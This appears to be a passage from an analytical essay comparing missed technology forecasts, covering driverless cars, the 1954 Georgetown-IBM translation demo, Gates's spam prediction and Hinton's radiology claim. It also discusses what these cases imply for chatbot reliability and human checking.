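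The five-year forecast was due by September 2017. At least one member of the public had ridden in a driverless car by then. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype with no steering wheel. From April 2017 some families in Phoenix could call a car from Waymo, the separate company that Google's project had become, but an employee sat behind the wheel. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public only in October 2020, in some of Phoenix's suburbs. The five-year forecast therefore came true about three years late, and the ten-year forecast about two years early.

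### Urmson's son

At the end of his March 2015 talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, showed a picture of his two sons. The elder was 11 and could get a driving licence in four and a half years. "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen," Urmson said, which implied a deadline of about September 2019.

That is more a commitment than a forecast, and he had just said that the date was hard to predict. But he repeated it, and journalists took it as a timetable. Fortune (2015) reported in October that Urmson had indicated four years when asked when such a car would be on sale. Most car executives then said a decade or more. Their estimates were closer, since by the autumn of 2019 nobody could buy a driverless car, and Waymo's service covered only part of greater Phoenix, mostly with an employee on board.

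Urmson left Google in 2016 and co-founded Aurora, which develops self-driving software. In a 2019 interview with Slate, excerpted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he predicted "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years, robots in a handful of cities within about five to ten years, and 30 to 50 years before they were everywhere. His first two estimates have held up well. Waymo's whole fleet was 672 cars when it recalled their software in June 2024.

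### Lyft and the car makers

In a September 2016 essay, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. He also predicted that private car ownership would all but end in big American cities by 2025. Lyft offered no driverless rides at the time. Five years later it still offered none, and it had sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary. Private car ownership was still common in big American cities in 2025.

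Nissan said in August 2013 that it would have commercially viable self-driving technology in several models by 2020. Ford said in August 2016 that it would have large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride-hailing service in 2021. General Motors (GM), which had bought the San Francisco start-up Cruise, told investors in November 2017 that it expected to run robotaxis at large scale in dense cities in 2019.

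Nissan's best system in 2020 let drivers take their hands off the wheel on some motorways but required them to watch the road. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, but only at night and in part of the city.

The table puts these forecasts in order, together with those of Elon Musk and Waymo. The delays run to December 2026.

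| Forecast | Deadline | What existed when it was made | Verdict and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can experience self-driving cars | September 2017 | A dozen test cars with drivers | Met late, by 3 years |
| Brin, 2012: commercially available | September 2022 | The same | Met |
| Nissan, 2013: self-driving technology in several models | End of 2020 | Prototypes | Missed, 6 years so far |
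| Urmson, 2015: his son won't need a licence | About September 2019 | Test cars with drivers | Missed, 7 years so far in most places |
| Musk, January 2016: summon a car from across the country | January 2018 | A feature for moving a car in and out of a garage | Missed, nearly 9 years so far |
| Ford, 2016: a car without a steering wheel, in high volume | End of 2021 | A few dozen test cars | Missed, 5 years so far |
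| Zimmer, 2016: most Lyft rides | September 2021 | No driverless rides | Missed, 5 years so far |
| Musk, October 2016: a demonstration drive from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Driver assistance | Missed by Tesla; a customer made a similar trip 8 years late |
| GM, 2017: robotaxis at large scale | End of 2019 | Cruise test cars with drivers | Missed; a small service ran in 2022 and 2023 |
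| Waymo, 2018: cars for a million trips a day | 2022 | Driverless tests near Phoenix | Missed, 4 years so far |
| Musk, 2019: a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | None | Missed, 6 years so far |
| Urmson, 2019: hundreds or thousands of vehicles | Mid-2024 | A small service near Phoenix, mostly with drivers | Met |

The two forecasts marked "met" are among the most modest in the table. One had a ten-year deadline, and the other required only a few hundred vehicles. Most of the missed forecasts required a large fleet, a private car that could drive itself almost anywhere, or both.

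### Tesla: ten years of next year

On 19 October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told reporters on a call that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive itself from a home in Los Angeles to Times Square and then park. "I feel pretty good about this goal," he said (Business Insider, *Elon Musk*, 2016). According to Fehrenbacher (2016), he also said that every car Tesla was making had Level 5 capability. He was referring to the cameras and computer, because the software didn't exist yet.

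In spring 2017, BGR's *Elon Musk Says A Model S Will Drive Itself* reported that Musk had renewed his promise of a self-driving coast-to-coast trip, for that November or December. In February 2018, after the deadline had passed, Musk said Tesla could probably do it in three months, or six "in the outside", according to Gizmodo. At the end of 2017, Tesla's customers had Autopilot, which kept a car in its lane and at a safe distance from other cars on a motorway while the driver watched.

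In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He reasoned that Tesla had sold, or soon would sell, a million cars with the right hardware, and that a software update could turn them all into taxis overnight. The plan would have been sound if the software had been ready, but in October 2020 Tesla was only beginning to let a small group of customers test automatic driving on city streets while ready to take over.

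Tesla's hardware was also less capable than Musk had thought. In January 2025 he conceded that the company would have to replace the HW3 computer in cars whose owners had paid for "Full Self-Driving". At the shareholders' meeting on 3 December 2026 he said that HW3 also had a hardware bug. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, the bug cuts HW3's memory bandwidth to an eighth of its successor's, instead of the roughly one third Tesla had planned on. About four million cars have HW3.

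Musk kept repeating the forecast most years. In January 2021 he was highly confident that Teslas would drive more reliably than people that year, and in January 2022 he said he would be shocked if that didn't happen by the end of the year. Musk may have been judging by the software's often impressive rate of improvement, without knowing how many rare problems were left.

Around New Year 2026, a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported that his car had driven itself from Los Angeles to the coast of South Carolina without him taking over. He sat in the driver's seat throughout, as a Tesla employee probably would have in the 2017 demonstration. The car could therefore do roughly what Musk had promised for that demonstration, eight years late. It still couldn't cross the country to its owner with nobody inside, as he had promised in January 2016.

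### From Austin to eight cities

Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin on 22 June 2025 with a small number of cars and invited passengers. An employee sat in the front passenger seat to stop the car if necessary, so the service wasn't driverless. A month later Musk predicted that it would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year, if regulators agreed. At the end of the year it covered Austin and, with an employee in the driver's seat, the San Francisco Bay Area.

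Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla was removing the safety monitors from its cars in Austin, but for months only part of the fleet ran without them. *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese report on data from an independent tracking site, said the removal may have been completed about seven months after the announcement. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) also said only that it may have been completed.

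After that, the total distance Tesla's cars had driven without a monitor roughly tripled every six or seven weeks. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports 380,000 miles by late July and a million by 3 September. *特斯拉股东大会* (财闻, 2026) reports, from Tesla's own figures, that the total passed 3.3 million in October and had reached 10 million by December. The service now runs without monitors in eight cities in Texas and Florida, though cars in the Bay Area still have them.

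Ten million miles is an achievement, but it falls far short of the 2019 forecast of a million robotaxis. A fleet of that size would cover the same distance if each car drove ten miles.

Tesla reports that between 22 January and 18 October its driverless cars injured nobody, set off no airbags and hit no pedestrians or cyclists. The cars drove 3.3 million miles in that time. Americans suffer about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so drivers with an average record would expect about 2.5 injuries over that distance and would have about an 8% chance of none. The record therefore suggests that Tesla's cars are safer than average drivers, but it is not quite enough to rule out luck. City streets are probably more dangerous per mile than the national average, which strengthens the evidence, but Tesla chose the streets and counted the injuries itself, which weakens it.

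Musk's forecasts still slip. In January he expected Europe and China to approve Tesla's supervised system by February, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). At Tesla's December shareholder meeting, he expected EU approval that month and hoped for China's as well. He also said that Tesla would sell a few Cybercabs in December, which would let people buy the kind of car that reporters asked Urmson about in 2015. The Cybercab is a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, and it starts at $29,990 plus $299 a month for the driving software. *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Tesla's employees have to move stuck cars remotely, and that the software that would let an owner do it isn't finished.

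### Waymo: small areas, then more of them

Waymo chose to start driving without a human driver in a few places. It maps an area in detail, tests there with employees in the cars, and then runs the cars without the employees. The cars don't leave the mapped area, which makes the problem smaller because engineers can find the awkward junctions and bus lanes in advance.

Waymo's plans were far too optimistic. In March 2018 it announced it would buy up to 20,000 electric Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day by 2022. Two months later it agreed to add up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. The service it launched in Phoenix that December still had employees behind the wheel. By 2022 Waymo had hundreds of cars and offered driverless rides to the public in greater Phoenix and to selected riders in San Francisco.

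Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024 and its Los Angeles service that November. In September 2026, it began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put its total at 14 cities. The riders admitted in San Diego and Tampa that month had signed up in advance. On 14 October, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone in those two cities and San Antonio could now use the app. Later that month, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported another large extension of its service areas.

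The best figures come from California, where companies have to report to the Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) gives 1,528,823 driverless rides for September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was about 50% more than a year earlier. But rides for the full quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter, partly, it seems, because Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

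Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), a blog post on estimates by Bloomberg, suggests a national total of about 130,000 trips a day. That figure is uncertain, but even if it is right, Waymo is providing about an eighth of the daily trips it had planned for 2022.

### What the remote staff do

Driverless cars still get help from people. When a Waymo car encounters something it can't interpret, it can send its camera views to an employee, who can answer a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggest a path. Waymo says the car remains in control of the driving.

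Hubbard reports 161,824 stops with remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four per hundred rides and one every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so these stops increased as fast as the miles driven.

Brin's 50,000 miles and the Californian figure of one stop in 206 miles measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the cars have got worse. Brin was counting the times a driver had to prevent danger, on the cars' best run up to then. The Californian figure counts every time a stopped car got help, and most of those stops probably involved no danger. But the figure does matter for the economics. A service that needs a person for a minute or so every 206 miles is much cheaper to staff than a taxi company, although it still has to have enough people available when many cars need help at once.

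On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases they also sent a request to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. This safeguard worked well when one car had an unusual problem, but this time hundreds of cars had the same problem, and so many sent requests at once that the replies came late. Cars stood still in junctions, and Waymo suspended the service.

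### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

The strongest evidence that any driverless service is safe comes from Waymo's comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. The method has four steps:

1. Waymo counts crashes in its cars when nobody is driving, using the reports that federal rules require.
2. The researchers take police-reported crashes and total mileage for human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
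3. They adjust the human figures upwards for injuries that nobody reported to the police, and reweight them towards the streets where Waymo drives most.
4. They divide crashes by miles on both sides and compare the rates, separately for each type and severity of crash.

In a paper for the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with a human benchmark. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

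Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re instead used insurance claims, which take account of who was responsible for a crash. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, compared with about 78 and 26 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

The exact percentages call for caution. Waymo employees wrote the first study and helped write the second, though outsiders can check much of the crash data. The adjustment in step 3 relies on estimates of how many injuries go unreported, and a smaller adjustment would make human drivers look better. The human average also includes drunk drivers and twenty-year-old cars without automatic brakes, so a sober person in a new car is safer than that average. Swiss Re tested the effect of older cars by comparing Waymo only with recent models, and the reductions were nearly as large. The 85% figure is based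 on very few crashes because serious crashes are rare.

None of these objections seems large enough to account for the whole 80% or 90% reduction in injuries. Waymo's cars very likely injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets. The studies' results can't be generalized to freeways, snow, or other companies' cars.

Waymo's collision rate in California isn't directly comparable with the national crash rate for human drivers. Hubbard reports 201 Waymo collisions in California in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, about three times the 1.9 reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the Californian count includes any contact, however light, and people don't call the police when someone backs into their bumper at walking pace. It is more useful to compare Waymo's rate with its own past rates, and 6.0 was the lowest of the seven quarters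 for which such figures exist.

### How Cruise ended

Cruise had the same permits as Waymo in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her before it stopped. Its software classified the crash as a side impact, for which the normal response was to pull over, so the car started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

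Pulling over after a crash is usually right, but the engineers had not foreseen that a person might be underneath the car, and the car couldn't detect her there.

California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented what happened, since officials did not initially learn of the dragging from Cruise. The permits depended on trust, which the crash destroyed even though Cruise's technology was no worse than it had been the day before. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars nationwide, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after investing more than $10 billion in it.

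### Why the demonstrations came first

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University drove from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98% of the way, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Steering in a lane on a clear motorway was already close to solved 25 years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public.

The remaining problems were mostly rare events, which Brin described in 2012 as "a long list of eventualities". Urmson gave examples in his talk, including one from Mountain View, where a Google car encountered a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck in circles in the road. The car slowed down and waited, though nobody would have thought to write a rule for that situation.

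Each situation on the list is rare, but there are so many that a car meets one of them often. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and a car meets each of them once in ten million miles on average. It will then meet one of them about every thousand miles, and fixing the hundred most recent kinds will prevent only 1% of these encounters. This is why a team can fix something every day for a year and its cars can still need help about as often as before.

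Some problems also recur after everyone thinks they are solved. Urmson said in a 2015 talk that a school bus needs special treatment. In late 2025, Austin's school district recorded Waymo cars passing stopped school buses about 20 times, and Waymo had to recall its software.

Urmson also estimated how reliable a driverless car's decisions would have to be. People make a mistake that leads to an accident about once every 100,000 miles, he said, while a self-driving system makes about ten decisions a second, or roughly 1,000 per mile. To match people, it can therefore afford one accident in

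100,000 × 1,000 = 100,000,000 decisions,

which is eight nines. If Karpathy's two or three nines in five years were typical, eight would take between 13 and 20 years. Google started in 2009, so that gives a date between 2022 and 2029. The estimate is crude, since most of those decisions are trivial and a car can often correct a poor one a tenth of a second later. Still, it comes much nearer to what happened than the forecasts by people who had watched a good demonstration.

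### 275 million miles

Showing that a driverless car is safe enough takes far longer than giving a demonstration. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without killing anyone to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles.

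Call the chance of a death in any one mile *F*, so that the chance of getting through a mile without one is *R* = 1 − *F*. The chance of *n* such miles in a row is *Rⁿ*. If the cars were just as deadly as human drivers, a clean record over *n* miles would then be luck with probability *Rⁿ*. For 95% confidence, this probability has to fall to 5%:

*Rⁿ* = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(*R*).

With *F* = 0.0000000109, the numerator is −2.996 and the denominator is −0.0000000109, so *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles, less than 0.5% of that distance.

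The numerator is nearly 3, so showing that something fails less than once in *N* tries takes about 3*N* tries without a failure.

That rule also applies to demonstrations. If Tesla had completed its coast-to-coast drive in 2017, about 2,800 miles without any help, it would have shown with 95% confidence that the car needed help less than once every 930 miles or so. By Urmson's figure, people drive more than 100 times as far between accidents. The drive would have been weaker evidence if Tesla had tried several times and shown only the best attempt.

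275 million miles is also the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock worked out harder ones as well:

| What the cars have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
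| A rate 20% lower than people's (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put Waymo about 200 million miles ahead of Tesla in September 2026. That is more than enough to compare injury rates, especially as the difference from human drivers is much more than 20%, but it isn't enough to compare death rates. At the average human rate, there would have been about two deaths over that distance. Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes by the end of 2025. In both, other drivers or riders ran into them, but the RAND rate counts every death, whoever is to blame. One death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 578 million.

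Waymo now drives 33 million miles a quarter in California alone. At that rate, it would take about two years to drive another 275 million miles there, and 66 years to drive the 8.8 billion needed for a precise death rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by driving alone and also need other methods, such as simulation and pilot schemes. Google was already simulating three million miles of driving a day in 2015, but a simulator tests a car only on situations that somebody has thought of or recorded.

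A driving record is evidence about the software that drove the miles, however many miles there are. After a large update, the old record is still some evidence about the new software, but nobody can say exactly how much.

### Where chatbots differ

Driverless cars and language models both handled typical cases years before rare ones, and the people closest to the work wrongly thought the typical cases were most of the job. Both also succeeded first in limited settings. Waymo succeeded first on a few mapped streets, and agents succeeded first in programming, where tests can catch their mistakes. Forecasts of a general solution did worse in both fields.

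The comparison between driverless cars and chatbots is a poor guide to dates, though, because chatbots could be released before they were reliable. Nobody could sell a driverless ride that was right 90% of the time, but OpenAI could release ChatGPT at about that level, and hundreds of millions of people found it useful. When reliability came later than forecast, car companies had no service to offer, while chatbot companies had one that made mistakes, which is easier to describe as success.

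One reason for the difference is that mistakes on the road do more harm, as Patel told Karpathy. But that gap in harm narrows once an agent can spend money, delete files or give someone a dose of medicine.

Chatbots have their clearest advantage over driverless cars in testing. By the rule of three, about 3,000 correct answers in a row would show that a model is wrong less than once in a thousand questions of a given kind. A developer can generate 3,000 answers in minutes and put the same questions to its next model, whereas a car company has to drive the miles again. Marking the answers is harder. A crash is obvious, but when people checked OpenAI's automatic grader, they agreed with only 75% of its judgements on factual claims. Nobody can establish an error rate of one in a thousand with a grader like that, however many answers the model produces.

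Developers also update chatbots far more quickly than car companies update their driving software, and with less testing. This speeds up improvement, but it also means reliability can drop without warning, as when GPT-5.1 made more major errors than GPT-5.

Urmson considered the ability to abstain one of the main differences between a self-driving car and a driver-assistance system. If a pedestrian might be about to step into the road, an assistance system can't brake on suspicion alone, because doing so repeatedly would soon infuriate the car's owner. A self-driving car can slow down, take a better look and then decide. Waymo's remote assistance extends this idea. But a car can't abstain for long, because a car stopped in a junction is a danger, as the power cut in San Francisco showed. A chatbot can say "I don't know" at any moment, and the only harm is a disappointed user. In this respect,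 reliability ought to have been easier for language models. They still often guess, more because of how developers train and test them than because of any limit of the kind that held back cars.

The last difference is how much time a person has to check the system. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can take an hour to look it up, while a driver has perhaps a second. Google's experience with cars suggests that the extra time will improve human checking of text less than one would expect. In 2013 it lent self-driving cars to 100 employees from outside the project, gave them two hours' training and told them to pay attention to the road. While travelling at 65 miles per hour, one man noticed that his phone was running out of power, turned round to get a laptop out of his bag, turned round again for the cable, and plugged in the phone.

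"The better the technology gets, the less reliable the driver is going to get," Urmson concluded, and Google gave up on cars that depend on a person to take over. The lawyers who cited cases invented by chatbots had far more than a second to catch the errors, but they didn't check because they also trusted the technology too much. Google could respond by building cars that need no driver. A company that sells a chatbot for legal research can't remove the lawyer until the chatbot's error rate is low enough for a court, so for now it depends on a kind of human supervision that Google had stopped trusting by 2015.

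## Machine translation, spam and radiology

Translators had to correct computers' work decades before lawyers did. On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto cards, and every six or seven seconds the machine printed a translation, such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

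IBM's 1954 press release *701 Translator* quotes a forecast by Leon Dostert, the Georgetown professor behind the project, who had set up the interpreting system for the Nuremberg trials. He said that in five years, perhaps three, electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". He added that nobody could yet feed a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out.

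Later retellings dropped these hedges, as happened with Altman's answer in Delhi. History of Information, a reference website, says participants claimed that translation would be "a solved problem" within three to five years.

### Six rules and 250 words

The program had a dictionary of 250 entries and six rules. Code numbers attached to the entries determined when the machine applied a rule. For example, "major general" in Russian is *gyeneral mayor*, with "general" first. *Gyeneral* carried the code 21 and *mayor* carried 110. When the machine reached a 110, it checked for a 21 before it and, if it found one, printed the two words in reverse order.

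The linguists had fitted the codes to the sentences. Hutchins reconstructs the program in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* and finds one long chain of searches that was there only to translate a single phrase as "site" instead of "place of target". None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Hutchins doesn't consider the demonstration a fraud, because the program ran and could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same pattern. But the sentences on other subjects, which the newspapers liked best, depended on entries written for the demonstration.

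Dostert thought about 100 rules might be enough for scientific writing. But rules can interfere with each other, and going from six rules to 100 increases the number of pairs that could conflict from 15 to 4,950.

The demonstration did raise money. According to Hutchins, the Central Intelligence Agency provided about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. The new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

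### The box in the pen

The best-known objection came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had appointed in 1951 to survey the prospects for machine translation. By 1958 the field employed about 150 people in the United States, according to Bar-Hillel (1960). In an appendix to his 1960 survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, he asked how a computer would translate the sentence "The box was in the pen" in a story about a small boy who has just found the toy box he was looking for.

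"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Readers choose the enclosure at once because they know a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The story doesn't give these sizes, so a program can't find them by examining more of the surrounding words.

Colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel replied that this would take a universal encyclopedia, and that even this would be too small. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same. Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" could determine the meaning of "pen".

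He admitted that he didn't know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they occur at all, somebody has to check the translation. He therefore recommended that machines produce drafts and people correct them, a job known as post-editing.

Bar-Hillel also warned of the "80% fallacy", the belief that a team has little work left once it has solved 80% of a problem. He expected the remaining 20% to take many times the effort of the first 80%. Karpathy made a similar point about nines of reliability 65 years later.

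### ALPAC's verdict

In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), appointed on behalf of the government agencies that funded the research, reported on the results. The National Academies' *The Present State of Machine Translation*, a chapter of the report, says there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, "and none is in immediate prospect". When Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it needed people to edit the machine's translation. The edited translation took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

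The committee cited a test in which people read Russian scientific documents in three versions. The figures compare each machine version with a human translation.

| Subject and version | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw machine output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, post-edited | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
| Earth sciences, raw machine output | 16% lower | 21% slower | 25% lower |
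| Earth sciences, post-edited | 5% lower | 11% slower | 23% lower |

These losses are smaller than the chapter's samples suggest. One system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another translated cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics".

ALPAC noted that the sentences from 1954 read better than the output of ten years later and called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the comparison was unfair because the later systems had to translate text that nobody had chosen for them. The 1954 sentences had been chosen for the demonstration, which also made it poor evidence for Dostert's forecast.

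The National Academies' *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics* puts government spending on machine translation at about $20 million over ten years and credits the work with great benefits to linguistics. Even so, American research on machine translation shrank. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose" and that only a few institutions still had projects.

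### Sixty years late

Dostert's forecast had not come true even by its later date, January 1959. The systems that eventually succeeded learned from large collections of text and translations instead of following rules that linguists had written. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and general-purpose language models have since overtaken specialised systems. *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (Dranch, 2025) reports that Google Translate and DeepL scored below language models on every task in the 2025 round of WMT, an annual comparison of translation systems.

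WMT also has experts mark the errors in professional human translations, which it enters alongside the machine translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that a human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three pairs in 2024. That year the human entries came sixth and ninth of 19 from English to German, eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, and second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese. Several systems beat the translators WMT had hired, but some of the human translations were far from perfect, so the results don't show that machines beat the best translators.

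Dostert was right that computers would be able to translate useful text in several languages, but it happened about sixty years later than he predicted. The delay was mainly because modern translation needed a different technique, which adding more rules to the 1954 program would not have produced.

Bar-Hillel's record is mixed. In 1960 he said that high-quality, fully automatic translation would not come in the foreseeable future, and he was right on any ordinary reading of "foreseeable". Bar-Hillel (1962) made the stronger claim that the quality of machine translation, even of scientific material, "will never approach that of qualified human translators". The WMT results count against that forecast, so it is scored as missed.

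Sentences like his still cause translation errors, though. Today's language models can explain the box in the pen, but that example is famous and was probably in their training data. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) collected new ones, including "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a word for female nurses, although holders of a men's record must be men.

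The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed about 42% of the examples in the evaluation set, GPT-5.6 Sol about 32% and Google Translate about 2%. These figures are a poor measure of everyday translation, because contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten systems had failed it. Newer models have since come out.

Zouhar and colleagues then showed models the rule for checking each translation, for example that the word for "nurse" must not imply a woman. The average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%, though a large rise was likely because many of the rules nearly state the answer. When the models had to write their own rules first, the rate reached only 13%. Modern models often have the knowledge that Bar-Hillel thought a machine could never have, but fail to recognize that a sentence requires it.

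His practical suggestion, post-editing, is still good advice. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank that year's entries. Machine translations that people had corrected had an average rank of 1.3, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. According to the paper, the model may simply rank translations higher when they follow the original closely.

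### Gates and the end of spam

Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, set a firmer deadline than Dostert. "Two years from now, spam will be solved," he told an audience at the World Economic Forum in January 2004, according to CBS News' *Gates*. He proposed three ways to make strangers prove that their e-mail was worth reading:

- The sender solves a puzzle that only a person can solve.
- The sender's computer does a calculation for each message. This costs an ordinary user almost nothing but is very expensive for someone sending millions.
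- The sender puts up a small sum, which the recipient can keep if the message turns out to be spam. Gates expected this method to dominate in the long run.

The calculation scheme assumes that spammers pay for their own computers. If each message takes ten seconds of computing, one machine can send at most 8,640 messages a day, which would ruin most spammers. But a spammer who has secretly taken over 10,000 other people's computers can still send 86 million a day. Spammers were making heavy use of such networks by the deadline, as a blogger complained in *What happened to the promised spam solution* (2006). The payment scheme's weakness was that e-mail providers and their customers all over the world had to adopt it.

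Spam made up about 60% of e-mail when Gates made his prediction, according to Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*. Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong* reported that Microsoft later put the share at 97%. The two figures come from different companies, so the comparison is approximate, but they imply a rise from 1.5 spam messages for every genuine one to about 32. To keep the ratio of spam to genuine mail in an inbox the same, a filter had to let through a share of spam about 21 times smaller. Spam's share of e-mail has fallen since, but the security company Kaspersky still classed about 47% of e-mail as spam in 2024.

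### Tolerable without being solved

Most of the reduction in spam came from filters rather than from the puzzles and payments Gates had expected to stop it. A common type, the Bayesian filter, learns from old mail how often each word appears in spam compared with genuine messages. A message might have odds of 1.5 to 1 of being spam before the filter reads it. If it contains one word that is ten times as common in spam and another that is five times as common in genuine mail, the odds become 1.5 × 10 ÷ 5, or 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

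Spammers responded by adding random text and putting their messages in images, according to the 2006 blog post. Large providers could respond in turn because they saw so much mail. Microsoft ran more than 100,000 "trap" accounts to attract spam, according to *Gates Wants to Can Spam — Fast*, a report published a year after the forecast.

By 2008, one Gmail user thought the spam problem was over. His post *Bill Gates was right about spam* (2008) reported that Gmail had caught 19,326 spam messages in 30 days and let none through. By the rule of three, that is good evidence that the filter missed fewer than one in 6,400 of the spam messages he received. He also said it had flagged no genuine messages, which is harder to be sure of without checking all 19,326.

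Whether spam counts as solved depends on the definition, as Digital Trends' *Update on Microsoft’s Spam Solution Promise* pointed out at the time of the deadline. Spam still used a great deal of bandwidth and storage, even if people with good filters saw little of it. In 2004, a Microsoft spokesman had made a softer forecast to Datamation, saying spam would be "down to a very manageable level" and "almost an afterthought".

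Gates's prediction, as he worded it, counts as missed. In CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, a security executive said readers only had to look in their inboxes to see this. The spokesman's version came true about two years late for users of the best filters. Technical and institutional problems both slowed progress, but the biggest obstacle was that spammers changed tactics whenever a defence worked.

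Spam became tolerable because a filter's mistakes are usually easy to correct. A person can quickly recognise and delete a stray advertisement, and can recover a genuine message from the junk folder. An invented court case is harder to spot because it looks like a real one. Fewer errors are therefore less reassuring with hallucination than with spam, unless something else can identify the errors that remain.

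### Hinton's advice to radiologists

In autumn 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked part-time at Google, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, because it could learn from far more scans than any doctor sees. He added that it might take ten years, but that there were already plenty of radiologists.

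The first impressive result came within about a year, when researchers at Stanford University reported that their program, CheXNet, had beaten the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on a test of 420 chest X-rays.

Results like this didn't always carry over to other hospitals. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a similar program on X-rays from two American hospital systems. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.93 on new images from the same two systems and 0.82 on images from a third. The program had probably learned to recognise the hospital as well as the disease, and recognising the hospital doesn't help with images from a new one. About 34% of the X-rays from one of the original systems showed pneumonia, against 1% from the other, so guessing "pneumonia" for every image from the first would have scored 0.86.

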